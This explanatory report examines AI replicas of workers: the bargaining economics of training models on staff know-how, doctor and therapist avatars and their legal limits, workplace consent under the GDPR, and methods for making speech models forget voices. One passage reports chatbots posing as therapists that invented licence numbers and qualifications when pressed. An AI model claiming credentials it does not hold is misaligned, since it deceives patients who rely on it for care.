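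The researchers estimate that the company could have handled the same number of problems with 12 per cent fewer working hours, equivalent to 12 jobs in a team of 100 full-time agents. The company wouldn't necessarily cut those jobs, because quicker service might encourage more customers to ask for help. Newer agents were less likely to quit if they had the assistant, although managers may have given it to people they expected to stay.

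Later studies add only a little. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, also suggests that AI can disrupt how top agents work. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found no net gains in earnings or hours among workers who had adopted AI chatbots, but they studied people who used the tools, not people whose work had trained them. There is still little direct evidence on whether agents lose pay or jobs after a company trains a model on their chats. The 12 per cent estimate is also a poor guide to 2026, because today's models can do far more of the job than GPT-3 could.

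### What a copy does to bargaining power

A company could once use a skilled worker's know-how only by employing her. If she left, most of it went with her, so she could ask for a share of what it was worth. She loses much of that bargaining power if the company controls an AI copy of her know-how.

Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed the standard economic theory of this kind of bargaining between 1986 and 1990. They started from the fact that contracts are incomplete, meaning that none can cover every situation. When something unforeseen happens, whoever owns an asset decides how to use it. How two sides share their gains therefore depends on what each could do without the other. Someone who expects a small share has less reason to spend time learning the job.

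*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) applies this theory to knowledge that only people on the spot have, such as what a café's neighbours like to eat. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could gather such knowledge, so local people had to make the decisions. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI increasingly lets a headquarters gather it.

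The model has a headquarters and two local managers. Suppose an hour spent learning about local tastes adds $60 to a café's takings. A manager who owns her café keeps all $60, because she could earn it without headquarters. If headquarters owns the café, the model's rule for sharing gains gives her only $30. As long as nobody else can use her knowledge, the business does better if she owns the café, because she then has more reason to learn.

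Once AI can record what the manager knows, headquarters can own that knowledge along with the café and run both cafés together. In the model, this is certain to create more value overall if λ > 1 + 3α. Here α is the share of her effort's value that she could realise without headquarters, and λ is how many times more valuable her effort becomes when headquarters coordinates the two cafés. In the $60 example α is 1, so coordination would have to make her effort more than four times as valuable to meet this condition. If she could realise only a tenth of the value alone, the threshold would be 1.3 times.

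Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that some knowledge will be hard to copy. People still do better than AI in rare situations with little training data, and the law may require a human to make the decision in fields such as medicine. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect these exceptions to cover a shrinking part of the economy, and warn that centralisation could discourage people from developing skills.

In their model, headquarters still needs the manager in order to benefit from her effort. Cullen, Li and Li (2025), in *Labor as Capital*, consider a harsher case, in which a company records how people work, trains an AI system on the records and can use it without them. Suppose a worker produces $100,000 of value a year, has no other job offer, and splits the gains from her employment equally with the company, so she earns $50,000. The company then trains a system that could produce $60,000 of value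 without her. Employing her now adds only $40,000, so her half is $20,000. She is as productive as before, but the company's profit from her job has risen from $50,000 to $80,000.

The example probably overstates her loss, because the model includes only one employer. A competitor without the system would still have to pay for her skill, and her own employer might have to match its offer. She would lose that protection if an AI supplier sold the competitor the same system.

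### Ten agents and a star

Suppose a firm has ten equally good support agents, and chats from any six of them are enough to train a model worth $1 million to the firm. Chats from the other four add nothing. Agreeing to supply chats costs each agent $500 in time and worry.

An agent who bargains alone might ask for $20,000. The company can refuse, because it can choose six of the other nine. Even if five of her colleagues have signed and the company needs only one more, it can turn to the remaining four, any of whom would rather have $600 than nothing. Another might accept $550, and the agents might keep undercutting one another until the price is close to $500. The company then pays about $3,000 for six agents' chats and keeps about $997,000.

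If the ten agree to sell only as a group, the company can't build the model without them. After the agents' $3,000 in costs, the two sides have $997,000 to share. An equal split gives the agents $498,500 plus their costs, which is just over $50,000 each. A tough negotiator might get the company a better deal, but the company could no longer make the agents compete with one another.

Five of the ten agents could block the model as a group, because the company needs at least six. If only four joined, they would have no power, since the company could use the other six.

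A star actor can block a deal by herself. Suppose a film would earn $1 million more with her replica than with any other performer's. Nobody can undercut her, so she can bargain for a share of that $1 million, and an equal split would give her about $500,000. The law also helps protect her from imitators, as it did Bette Midler. By contrast, a company that can't use one customer-service agent's way of calming customers can lawfully use another's.

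| Who bargains | What the buyer loses if talks fail | Likely payment |
|---|---|---|
| One agent out of ten | Nothing | About $500 |
| All ten agents together | A model worth $1 million | About $50,000 each |
| A star actor | $1 million in extra earnings | About $500,000 |

Autor and Thompson (2026) warn in *Beyond Job Displacement* of a similar divide across the whole economy, in which AI makes many people's expertise less valuable and a few people's more valuable. A few support agents might gain. The assistant that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied gave no suggestions on subjects for which it had too little training data. The only agent who understood such a subject could ask for much more than $500.

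Giving each worker a right to sell her data would not solve the ten agents' problem, because each agent would still have to compete with the other nine. A star could earn a great deal from such a right. In 2018, Imanol Arrieta-Ibarra, Jaron Lanier, Glen Weyl and others proposed treating "data as labor" and paying people for it. They were mainly concerned with people who use online platforms for free while producing data that trains the platforms' AI. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) include intellectual property protection for workers' expertise among the nine policies they consider in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*.

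Refusing to sell may not protect an agent's wage either. If her colleagues' records are as good as hers, the company can use them to build the same $60,000 system and offer her the same $20,000. Cullen and colleagues prove that when workers are interchangeable, individual ownership leaves each of them worse off than if the AI didn't exist. Under joint bargaining, the workers as a group are better off whenever AI raises total output. But the researchers don't model disputes within the group, and they acknowledge that high- and low-skilled workers could disagree seriously over how to divide the money.

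### Holding back

If workers expect an employer to use their know-how against them, they have a reason to hide it. In the model by Cullen and colleagues, hiding it takes effort and lowers the worker's current output and wage. In the extreme case where hiding is effortless, all workers hide all their know-how. The company then has neither the workers' output nor a useful AI system, and both sides are worse off than if the technology had never existed.

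Cullen and colleagues tested the idea on 1,039 full-time American workers in early 2025. Everyone watched a two-minute video about AI doing office tasks, but only half saw a version explaining that AI can learn those tasks from records of people at work. Those who saw that version scored 35 per cent higher on an index of unwillingness to share know-how with an employer, for example by documenting their work in detail. The index recorded what workers said they would do, and only one of its five measures showed a statistically significant difference on its own.

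The participants in a later version of the experiment all earned some income from answering surveys, and the researchers offered them $10 for permission to use their past answers. *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that among 971 participants, 41 per cent of those who had learned about AI training refused, compared with 25 per cent of the others. This is stronger evidence because refusing meant giving up $10.

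The earlier experiment also provides tentative evidence that competition limits what workers ask for. The researchers asked people what they would charge to take a 100-minute survey to help build an AI survey-taker. Those who had seen the video about training asked for $13 more than those who hadn't. But among people who were reminded that the researchers might use someone else's data if the price was too high, the difference was only $4. The estimates are imprecise, but the pattern is consistent with the ten-agent example.

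Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, asked 61 professionals in sales, marketing, management and human resources to handle a realistic problem from their field. Software then extracted reusable advice from their answers, and the researchers asked for permission to share it. Of the 31 people asked about sharing with other professionals, 30 agreed, compared with 23 of the 30 asked about sharing with an AI system. The participants had spent about an hour on an invented case, so they had less to lose than someone handing over years of client files.

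Self-employed people can react by moving their work to another platform, but employees usually can't. NYU Stern's *Research Highlights* describes research in which creators became less active on one platform after it launched an AI tool, and more active on another after that one banned AI.

Support agents may find it particularly hard to withhold their expertise from AI systems. Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise capture in workplace AI*, describe what can happen when an agent replaces an AI assistant's unsuitable reply with one that makes an exception for a customer in hardship. The company logs both replies, and a quality team approves hers as an example for future cases. Engineers can then use the pair to train the next assistant to prefer her reply. To keep her judgement out of the system, she would have had to send the unsuitable reply or stop using the assistant.

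An agent also achieves little by withholding her know-how if her colleagues have already taught the system most of it. In the model by Cullen and colleagues, each worker gains less from hiding know-how as the others share more. In the ten-agent example, withholding would work only if at least five agents did it.

None of these experiments tested whether people stop learning when they expect to be copied. MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) summarises a theory by Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar in which AI agents discourage learning for a different reason. People put less effort into learning when AI can do the work for them, and society's general knowledge shrinks because they no longer add to it.

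The support agents provide some evidence against this, at least for workers the assistant helps. When the assistant broke down, agents who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. The improvement appeared among agents who had followed its suggestions closely, which suggests they had learned from those suggestions. This evidence doesn't show whether top agents, who had less to learn from the assistant, kept looking for better solutions.

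A trial now under way may show whether rewards make workers more willing to share their knowledge with AI. In *Creating AI Coworkers*, registered by Cullen and a colleague, employees of a large consulting firm can train AI agents on what they know. The firm gives a randomly chosen half of them recognition, visibility and promotion opportunities for doing so. It also randomly varies whether it combines similar agents. The trial runs until July 2027.

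### Have wages already paid for it?

Many people think an employer has already bought whatever its staff produce at work. Cullen and colleagues asked participants whether paying for someone's work also entitles an employer to the by-products of that work, including recordings of how the person did it. Among those who had not seen the video about AI training, 50 per cent agreed and 14 per cent disagreed.

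Good arguments support this view. The employer pays for the agent's time, supplies the software and finds the customers. Companies have also long turned their best workers' methods into manuals and training courses, and a salesperson doesn't normally collect a royalty when her company puts her pitch in the handbook. Ekelhart and colleagues add that workers develop their judgement with help from colleagues, clients and the organisation, so neither side can rely on a simple claim of individual ownership.

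But a wage can include a price for training data only if the worker knew she was supplying it. Before watching the videos, only 9.5 per cent of participants in the study by Cullen and colleagues correctly answered all three questions about the role of human work in building AI. An agent who took her job in 2018 could hardly have bargained over a model that didn't exist. The argument is stronger for people who take jobs now, knowing that their employer trains AI on its staff. Even then, the ten-agent example suggests that an easily replaced worker would get little extra for her data.

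Sharing know-how also helps customers and novice workers. Chats averaged about 43 minutes without the assistant and were 3.7 minutes shorter with it. Customers were more polite, and their requests to speak to a manager fell by almost 25 per cent. Average satisfaction scores didn't change, so customers seem to have mainly saved time. Novices gained most, since they learned the job faster and could solve many more problems.

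These benefits are a strong reason to build such models, but they don't show that the company should keep all the money. If the ten agents received half the gain from their $1 million model, novices and customers could still have the same assistant. The main risk is that negotiations drag on or fail, which would leave everyone worse off. Negotiators should bargain over what remains after the cost of building and running the model, so that the company still has a reason to build it.

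Dividing the agents' half would be harder. Ekelhart and colleagues explain that once a model has been trained on many people's work, nobody can separate out one person's contribution, and engineers can only roughly estimate its influence. But the supplier of the support assistant knew which chats came from top performers and gave them extra weight in training. A company with such records could use the same weights to divide a bonus.

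## What else is at stake when the worker copied is a clinician?

A clinician who wants to sell the use of her work often has to involve other people, while an actor can sell a studio the use of her face by herself. Unlike a support agent's chats, which are mostly about software, a doctor's messages are about her patients' pregnancies, operations and fears, and those patients have signed nothing with the company that wants to copy her. She also practises under a licence that the state issued to her alone.

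Replicas of clinicians vary in how much of the person they copy. Some are avatars that speak to patients with a doctor's face and voice, and others are models tuned to one counsellor's way of talking. A few are chatbots that use little more than a therapist's name. In China, doctors' avatars already serve the public on a large scale, whereas the American studies described below are small trials.

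### Duan Tao and Martin Seligman

Duan Tao, a prominent obstetrician in Shanghai, created a double of himself for AQ, a health app also called Ant Afu and backed by the Chinese technology company Ant Group. Malay Mail (2026) describes a woman who asked the double most of the questions she had during her first pregnancy. The double had completed 160,000 consultations, 24 per cent of them with men, according to Yicai Global's *Ant Afu Has Become China's Top AI Health Management App*. More than 500 well-known doctors had avatars on the app, which had answered over 27 million queries, or roughly 54,000 per doctor.

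The avatars show the doctor's photograph and can hold simulated phone calls in a clone of the doctor's voice, according to a critique on a BMJ blog. Ant has since expanded their role, and FutureCIO reported in August 2026 that they collect patients' histories, conduct interviews before appointments and write follow-up summaries. The avatar of another doctor, Zhang Tao, can pass on a summary of its conversation when a patient moves on to the real doctor, according to Peking University.

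Duan told Yicai that about 70 per cent of patients' questions are basic and often repetitive, so he has a reason to delegate them. Zhang said earlier online services had burdened leading doctors by bringing them more patients. An avatar lets a famous doctor answer routine questions from the whole country, which could take some of that work from less famous doctors. Ant's consultation counts measure how much people use the avatars, but not whether the advice was right or anyone's health improved.

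Developers also built a chatbot, "Ask Martin", from the work and talks of Martin Seligman, a psychologist and a founder of positive psychology. The Institute of Coaching's *Positive Psychology and Coaching* reports that Seligman presented it at a 2024 conference as an example of how coaches could use technology to strengthen their relationships with clients. This suggests he approved of the bot by then, but it isn't evidence that anyone asked him before building it.

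Duan helped make his replica, but a developer can build a bot from a psychologist's books and lectures without the psychologist's help. Under American law, a psychologist who objected would generally have more control over the use of his name than over the use of his ideas. Published work should at least contain no patient's secrets that the author hasn't already disclosed.

### What patients made of their doctors' avatars

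Haider, Prabha and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Physician Avatars for Patient Education*, tested an avatar of a plastic surgeon at the Mayo Clinic in Florida on 30 of the surgeon's patients. They made it with HeyGen's software from photographs and a 15-second voice recording. A language model identified which of ten topics, such as pain or surgical drains, the patient was asking about, and the system played an answer that the surgical team had approved. It handled 297 of 300 questions correctly.

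All 30 patients rated the avatar trustworthy, and 26 recognised it as their surgeon. Fewer thought the voice matched, and only half said they would believe it was a real person. Each patient received $100 and already knew the surgeon. They heard only approved answers, so the result doesn't show whether patients would notice a wrong answer from an avatar of a surgeon they know. Haider and colleagues list this as a question for future experiments.

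They also suggest that openness about the technology increased patients' trust. But they told every patient that the avatar was artificial, so they had no uninformed group for comparison. *Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Strabismus Surgery Video-Based Education* (Chen, Stinnett and colleagues, 2026), a study at the University of California San Diego, gives some reason for doubt. In it, 30 patients watched a six-minute video about eye surgery, narrated by avatars of two real ophthalmologists. The patients generally hadn't realised that AI had made it, and they liked it too. One less impressed patient wrote, "Just film your own video if you feel it's important," but 25 of the 27 who answered a later survey said that knowing AI had made the video did not affect their view of its content.

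Neither trial measured whether patients recovered better or followed instructions more closely. *AI-Generated Avatar Videos for Postoperative Patient Education Among Health Care Workers* (Haider, Prabha and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence, from a randomised trial of 38 health workers that used generic avatars instead of copies of real doctors. People who watched the videos scored 8.89 out of 10 on a quiz, compared with 8.21 for those who read handouts, but a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. The viewers still rated their format much higher for helping them retain information, so patients' enthusiasm for an avatar may be a poor guide to what they have learned from it.

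### Patients' confidences

The Mayo and San Diego teams needed no patient records because their avatars read from scripts. A model that imitates how a therapist responds has to learn from something closer to therapy. *PsyDT* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a Chinese research prototype, started with 12 50-minute text sessions between one counsellor and 12 volunteers. The volunteers signed consent forms, and the counsellor removed sensitive details from the transcripts.

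GPT-4 then summarised the counsellor's language and technique, and used these summaries to expand 5,000 existing question-and-answer exchanges into long conversations in the same style. The team fine-tuned a small language model on these conversations. Two other AI models judged them about 70 per cent similar to the real sessions, which is a weaker test than asking the counsellor's clients.

The 12 sessions cost $2,000 to collect, so a clinic with years of recordings might already have enough material to copy every therapist it employs. But its clients came for treatment and, unlike Xie's volunteers, did not sign up for research. Their consent would also need to cover uses beyond training. Xie's team, for example, sent the transcripts through an outside company's model and printed one of the sessions in the paper.

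US federal privacy rules under HIPAA, a 1996 health insurance law, bind hospitals, most clinicians and the companies that handle records for them. A hospital may use records for treatment, payment and its own operations without asking each patient. Building a replica for an AI company to sell would generally go beyond those purposes, so the hospital would need patients' written authorisation or would have to remove whatever identifies them. A replica that a clinic uses only with its own patients is a harder case, because the clinic could argue that it is part of treatment or operations. A therapist's session notes have stronger protection if she keeps them separate from the main record.

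Removing identifying details is harder in therapy than in most medicine. The usual method is to delete 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most dates and voice prints. But a woman who describes her divorce from the only dentist in a small town has identified herself, even if her name is deleted. If a hospital knows that the remaining text could identify her, it cannot rely on this method.

HIPAA also may not apply to a consumer app that people confide in directly. In China, the Personal Information Protection Law treats health data as sensitive and generally requires separate consent to use it. Ant says its avatars learn from "each doctor's prior experience", according to FF News. If that experience includes consultation records, the patients would generally have to consent as well as the doctor.

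### A licence the replica does not hold

A clinician's name can influence patients even when the replica contains almost nothing else of the clinician. In 2022 the Swedish psychologist Birger Moëll made a chatbot of himself on Character.ai, a site where users create AI characters. He gave it his name, a profile picture and a few sentences of description, including the claim to be a licensed clinical psychologist. *Artificial Humans* (Moell, 2025) reports that one of the 27 testers "forgot that it was a bot and not Birger M", and that another said it gave very bad advice about symptoms related to dementia. A replica built on one of today's models would probably give better advice, but it still wouldn't be licensed.

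Moëll had a licence, but 404 Media's *Instagram's AI Chatbots Lie About Being Licensed Therapists* found that therapist characters made by users invented licence numbers and qualifications when pressed. State laws had long banned people from posing as doctors. California's ban explicitly covered only individuals and corporations, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 489* (2025), so it was unclear whether it applied to software.

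The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) prohibits any "term, letter, or phrase" in an AI system or its advertising that implies a licensed human is providing the care. Each use is a separate violation, and the relevant licensing board can seek a court order. A chatbot that introduced itself as Moëll's did would clearly violate this rule.

An authorised avatar of a real doctor is a harder case. A label such as "AI assistant, based on Dr Lee" makes it fairly clear that Dr Lee isn't there, though a board might still object to the title. If the avatar says "I'm Dr Lee, how is your wound?", the phrase probably breaks the law even though Dr Lee is licensed and agreed to be copied, because she isn't giving the advice. A cloned face or voice alone may not break the law, since it refers to words and letters. Another California law already requires many health providers to add a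 disclaimer when generative AI writes or speaks to patients about clinical matters, and to explain how to reach a human.

Illinois has gone further for therapy. Suppose a psychologist in Chicago agrees to let her clinic train a model on three years of recorded sessions, so that clients can talk to her replica between appointments. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, in force since August 2025, a therapist who uses AI to support her work when sessions are recorded must tell the client in writing what the AI is for and obtain consent. The client can revoke that consent, and accepting general terms of use doesn't count as giving it. The Act's examples of permitted support include keeping notes and finding referrals but not training a copy of the therapist, although the list is open-ended.

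Even if every client agreed, the replica could not legally do the job the clinic wants. The act forbids a licensed professional from letting AI engage in "therapeutic communication" with clients, which includes reassuring someone in distress. The replica could remind clients of appointments, and the psychologist could presumably use it to draft treatment plans for her to review. The regulator can impose penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

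The Illinois law exempts self-help material that does not claim to offer therapy, so a bot that taught Seligman's wellbeing exercises might be lawful where the psychologist's replica was not. That would depend largely on how the bot responded to a user who said she was suicidal. The act's definition of a licensed professional leaves out physicians, so its effect on a psychiatrist's replica is uncertain.

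### Responsibility for a wrong answer

If a replica tells a patient with a dangerous symptom to wait until Monday, the patient may want to sue the doctor whose face she saw, the hospital that offered the service, or the company that built it. Illinois permits some uses of AI in therapy, and for those it makes the licensed professional fully responsible for "all interactions, outputs, and data use". Elsewhere, who is liable depends mostly on general malpractice and product liability law. Malpractice claims usually require a relationship between doctor and patient, and it is uncertain whether asking a doctor's replica a question creates one.

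Making the copied doctor responsible for all her replica's answers would give her a strong reason to check them, but she could not check many. Reviewing each of his double's 160,000 consultations for one minute would have taken Duan about 2,700 hours, well over a year of full-time work. Ant says that the app does not make diagnoses and that it directs people who need one to human doctors. This reduces the risk but does not remove it, because deciding that a question is routine is itself a medical judgement.

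The Mayo team avoided the problem by approving every answer beforehand, so it was clear who vouched for the advice. But patients found the answers too general, and some complained that the information "wasn't specific to my surgery". Haider and colleagues want future versions to generate answers from a controlled set of documents. This would make the avatar more useful, but nobody would have approved its exact words.

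The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy has published advice that psychologists should consider whether a tool preserves their accountability before it becomes embedded in their practice, because it is "far easier to decline than to remove". For a replica, this would mean settling who pays for mistakes before patients start to rely on it.

### What doctors' organisations want

Doctors also face replicas made by strangers, such as fake videos of them endorsing unproven treatments. The American Medical Association responded in 2026 with a policy framework, *AI-Generated Deepfakes*, that covers hospitals as well as fraudsters. It describes a physician's name, voice, likeness and digital replicas as "not a transferable, sublicensable or implied asset of employment". Under the framework, a hospital could not obtain consent through an employment agreement or a general media release. It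 would need a separate agreement stating how, where, why and for how long it would use the replica, and the doctor could withdraw consent if the risks or her role changed.

These terms are stricter than those in the actors' agreements, which let a studio put its consent clause in the employment contract if the actor signs that clause separately. But the actors' terms bind studios, while the AMA's are only guidelines, which it hopes legislators will turn into law, JMIR reports. The framework also asks platforms and hospitals to prohibit AI-generated content from using health professionals' titles, which, read literally, would stop even an authorised avatar from using "Dr".

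Haider and colleagues raise questions that a hospital should settle before it scans anyone, including whether an avatar may keep working after the doctor leaves and whether her family may authorise its use after her death. The AMA's framework would let a departing doctor withdraw her consent, but it has no specific rule for a doctor who has died.

SEIU California, a union that represents many health workers, and the California Medical Association were the two sources of California's law on AI and health titles, according to the California Legislature's *AB 489* (2025). The law protects patients from being misled, but it doesn't give a copied nurse or doctor a fee or any say over her replica. A union contract could provide both, though it is unclear whether any clinicians' union has won such terms.

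The AMA's framework has no rule on using patient records for training. A hospital could therefore meet all the framework's conditions for a doctor's consent and still need permission from every patient whose messages it used to build her replica.

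## Can consent given at work be free, and can it be withdrawn?

Unions, legislators and doctors' organisations all rely on consent to protect people from being copied. That protection is worth little if a worker isn't free to refuse, or can't withdraw her consent once the company has built her replica.

Consent usually requires that a person know what she is agreeing to, agree to something specific, do so voluntarily, and be able to withdraw. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes these conditions law. *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), a body of regulators, add that she must agree through a statement or a clear action.

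### The four conditions in a job

Suppose Maria, the claims assessor, worked in Dublin instead of Boston, and her employer asked her to sign a form letting it use her "emails, documents and calls for AI purposes". Her consent would not be informed, because the form doesn't mention a twin, who could consult it or how long the insurer would keep it. Her consent would not be specific either, because "AI purposes" could mean a spam filter or a copy of Maria.

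A better form could solve both problems but not make her consent voluntary. Under the guidelines, consent is invalid if someone feels compelled to give it or would suffer for refusing. The EDPB thinks employees are unlikely to be able to refuse an employer without fearing the consequences, and concludes that employers should not rely on consent for most uses of staff data.

It allows exceptions when refusing has "no adverse consequences at all". In its example, a film crew is coming to an office, and staff who don't want to appear in the background get equivalent desks elsewhere until the crew leaves. Maria's consent might pass this test if assessors without twins kept the same pay, duties and prospects. Her consent would be doubtful if the insurer ranked staff by output and counted the claims their twins handled.

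A Hollywood producer may turn down an actor who refuses to be scanned, so an actor's consent to scanning would probably fail the European test. American contract law allows much more pressure of this kind.

The last condition, that the employee can withdraw her consent, depends on the same balance of power between her and her employer. The GDPR requires withdrawing consent to be as easy as giving it, but an employee who fears for her job when she signs the form will probably still fear for it a year later.

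### What an employer can do without consent

An employer that can't rely on consent may still be able to copy its staff, because consent is only one of the GDPR's six legal grounds for using personal data. *The WP29 Opinion 2/2017 on data processing at work*, the law firm Wikborg Rein's summary of earlier guidance from European regulators, lists a contract and the employer's "legitimate interests" as two others that employers can sometimes use. Under either ground, the use of data must be strictly necessary. The guidance also covers freelancers, according to Hunton's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Opinion on Data Processing at Work*.

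A contract is a good ground when the replica is what the parties agreed to make. A company that hires a voice artist to supply a synthetic station announcer has to process her recordings to make it. Maria's employer hired her to assess claims, which she can do without a twin, so the insurer would probably cite its legitimate interest in keeping her knowledge. It would have to explain why a written manual would not be enough and show that her interests did not outweigh its own.

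| Legal ground | What the employer must show | How the worker can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | She could refuse without losing anything | Withdraw at any time |
| Contract | The replica is necessary for what they agreed | Only by changing or ending the contract |
| Legitimate interests | The replica is necessary and her interests don't outweigh the employer's | Object; the employer must then stop unless it has compelling reasons |

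Whichever ground the insurer uses, Maria can ask for a copy of her personal data and find out why the insurer holds it, who receives it and how long it will be kept. This right of access could reveal a twin she didn't know about. She can also demand erasure if the insurer no longer needs the data, if it used the data unlawfully, if her objection succeeds, or if she withdraws consent and the insurer has no other ground. Erasure has exceptions. For example, the insurer may have a legal duty to keep her claim reports for years, though that duty would hardly require it to keep them in a twin.

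These rights might extend to the model as well as the files. European regulators said in December 2024 that a model designed to provide information about the people whose data trained it is not anonymous, which seems to cover a twin of a named employee. The European Commission has since proposed amending the GDPR to state that developing AI can be a legitimate interest and to give people an unconditional right to object. It is unclear whether that change has become law.

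### What workers say about being asked

Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues (2025), in *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*, interviewed seven visual artists and designers, six writers and seven programmers. Twelve were employees and eight were freelancers. Almost all wanted companies to ask before training AI on their work. They also wanted to know how long a company would keep the work, and to have enough time to decide. The few who thought consent unnecessary were employees who said their company owned the work anyway.

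Not all of the 20 people interviewed would have had a choice even if they had been asked for consent. One programmer said that "we can't really tell them they can't use our code for training". All of them wanted payment, but many of the employees thought their salary was enough until they left the company. Some wanted credit, while others did not want their names attached to a model that might produce something offensive.

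Several participants were relaxed about training because they thought AI was not yet good enough to replace them. One software engineer said he would be "a lot more reluctant" to agree if it could learn enough from his code to threaten his job prospects. Kyi and colleagues therefore recommend that companies ask for consent again as the technology improves. AI has become much better at programming since those interviews, so anyone who agreed because it seemed unable to replace them now has grounds to reconsider.

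Of the 88 crowd workers who tried twins in the study by Chan and colleagues, about 37 per cent were comfortable giving personal data to make their twin more accurate, and 31 per cent were uncomfortable. Being able to own their twin and earn money from it would have eased privacy worries for 28 per cent but increased them for 38 per cent. Nearly half said they would use such a twin again, but only 32 per cent would have accepted slightly lower pay in return for less work, while 41 per cent would not.

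These workers had tried the twin in a short study that paid $5. More than half relied on crowd work for their main income, so they would have faced a much harder choice if their platform had required a twin. Chan's team also interviewed five crowd workers and four researchers who hire such workers. The researchers generally preferred human answers, though two would consider AI at half the cost.

Voice artists have more experience of what happens after they sign. Sharma, Zhou and Berisha (2025), in *PRAC3 (Privacy, Reputation, Accountability, Consent, Credit, Compensation)*, interviewed 20 professionals with 4 to 20 years' experience. One described an audiobook contract that allowed voice replication in an attachment, "Exhibit A", which the publisher signed and the actor never saw. Another's contract for a game banned AI, but the developers had not seen the ban and synthesised the voice.

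The man who provided the original male voice for a big technology company's assistant agreed to a single session and a yearly fee for not working for competitors. His contract covered use "in any form or technology now known or unknown, in perpetuity". He later discovered that the company had rented his voice to others, and people asked whether he had made a hotel advertisement in Berlin. He said he had since negotiated better pay, but the original deal still kept his rate low.

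Even good terms are hard to enforce. The actors told Sharma and colleagues that they couldn't trace a recording after delivering it, and one said he could check whether a client kept to the agreement only if he happened to "catch it in the wild". Some had tried putting beeps in their audition recordings to make them useless for cloning, but most thought they might lose the job if they did this.

A larger study from the same research group, *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues, 2026), collected 1,067 reports of actual or feared misuse from 187 Americans, including 96 voice actors. One actor said a game company had cloned her voice to redo faulty lines instead of hiring her to record them again, and that she was taking legal action. People volunteered these reports, so the total doesn't measure how often misuse happens.

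### What a company can delete

Deleting every copy of a voice profile stops a company from generating speech with it, but the company can make another from a few seconds of audio. Deletion therefore achieves little unless the company also deletes the recordings or promises not to clone the voice again. The same is true of a fine-tuned model or add-on file made from one person's work. Deletion is simple if the company kept a separate file for each worker, but removing one worker's contribution is much harder if it trained a single file on a whole department.

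The company can remove Maria's documents and their index entries from a searchable archive, but her words may remain in colleagues' replies, meeting transcripts and any instruction file that software has already extracted from her emails. The company has to search for all of these, and a colleague may have a good reason to keep a message that quotes her.

Meeting recordings are especially difficult because they mix several people's speech. *Inference-Time Target Speaker Unlearning in LLM-Based Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) describes a system that would omit the words of anyone who has opted out, while still recording that someone spoke and when. When two people talk at once, suppressing one voice can damage the transcript of the other. The system also needs a short voice sample from each person who opts out, so a company using it to respect Maria's wishes would have to keep a recording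 of her voice.

Removing one person's data from a large model's weights is harder still. The surest method is to retrain the model from scratch without that data, which few companies would do for one former employee. Developers can instead use "machine unlearning", which adjusts an existing model to reduce the influence of particular data. This is cheaper than retraining, but developers can't easily prove that no influence remains, and further training can sometimes restore information that appeared to have been removed.

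Even completely removing a worker's data would rarely protect their job, because a pooled model trained on data from 300 agents would probably work just as well without one agent's data.

### Making a speech model forget a voice

Speech models have a further problem, because they can imitate people who were never in their training data. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, developed a way to make a model unable to copy a particular speaker. They started with VoiceBox, a system that clones a voice from a three-second clip, and chose ten speakers for it to forget. Their method works like this:

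1. The original model reads a sentence without any voice sample, so it invents a voice, which differs each time.
2. A second copy of the model receives the same sentence along with a clip of someone who has opted out. Training pushes it to produce the invented voice instead of that person's.
3. The second copy also trains on other speakers, so that it continues to clone them accurately.

The training program minimises a weighted sum of two errors, 0.8 × the error in step 2 + 0.2 × the error in step 3. The invented voices have to vary because someone could undo a fixed disguise, for example by raising a speaker's pitch again if the model had only lowered it.

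The team measured success with software that scores how alike two voices are. Pairs of real recordings averaged 0.66 when they came from the same speaker and 0.09 when they came from different speakers.

| Version of the model | Similarity to the ten forgotten speakers | Similarity to other speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.708 | 0.649 |
| Trained again without the ten speakers | 0.687 | 0.643 |
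| After the new method | 0.169 | 0.631 |

Retraining the model without the ten speakers' recordings barely helped, because it could still copy their voices from a short clip. Erasing a voice artist's recordings from the training data would therefore not stop the model from cloning her voice. With the new method, the model's imitations were about as different from the ten speakers' voices as many strangers' voices are. A panel of 25 listeners agreed, rating the similarity at 1.28 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for the original model. The method also worked on a speaker who was not in the training data.

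Making the model forget speakers took 145,000 further training steps, compared with 500,000 to train the original. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that forgetting one person could prevent the model from serving others who sound similar. They found little sign of this in their tests, which covered only ten forgotten speakers. They also say developers must be able to prove that a model has forgotten someone, which an outsider can't easily check.

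The method did much worse on another speech model, F5-TTS. *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (Lee, Shin and Lee, 2026) tested it on that model using the original team's code. The method took 430 hours on two graphics processors, reduced similarity only from 0.657 to 0.510, and made the model noticeably worse at cloning everyone else's voice.

Their alternative needs no training and is applied each time someone uses the model. It compares the model's internal activity for the person who opted out with the average for 30 other speakers, and treats the difference as the direction that represents her voice. It measures how far the activity points in that direction and subtracts 1.2 times that amount, only at the layers and moments where she stands out most. With a single recording of each person, this cut similarity from 0.657 to 0.477. For people the model had never heard in training, similarity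 fell from 0.668 to 0.488, and the share of words it got wrong rose from about 2 to 3.3 per cent.

Lee and colleagues' method lets a company add a person to the blocked list immediately, which suits a service with many customers. But it only partly suppresses the voice, and F5-TTS is open source, so anyone can run it without the block. Both methods let a company honour a withdrawal of consent on its own system, but neither can stop a stranger from copying the voice with another model and a clip from the artist's website.

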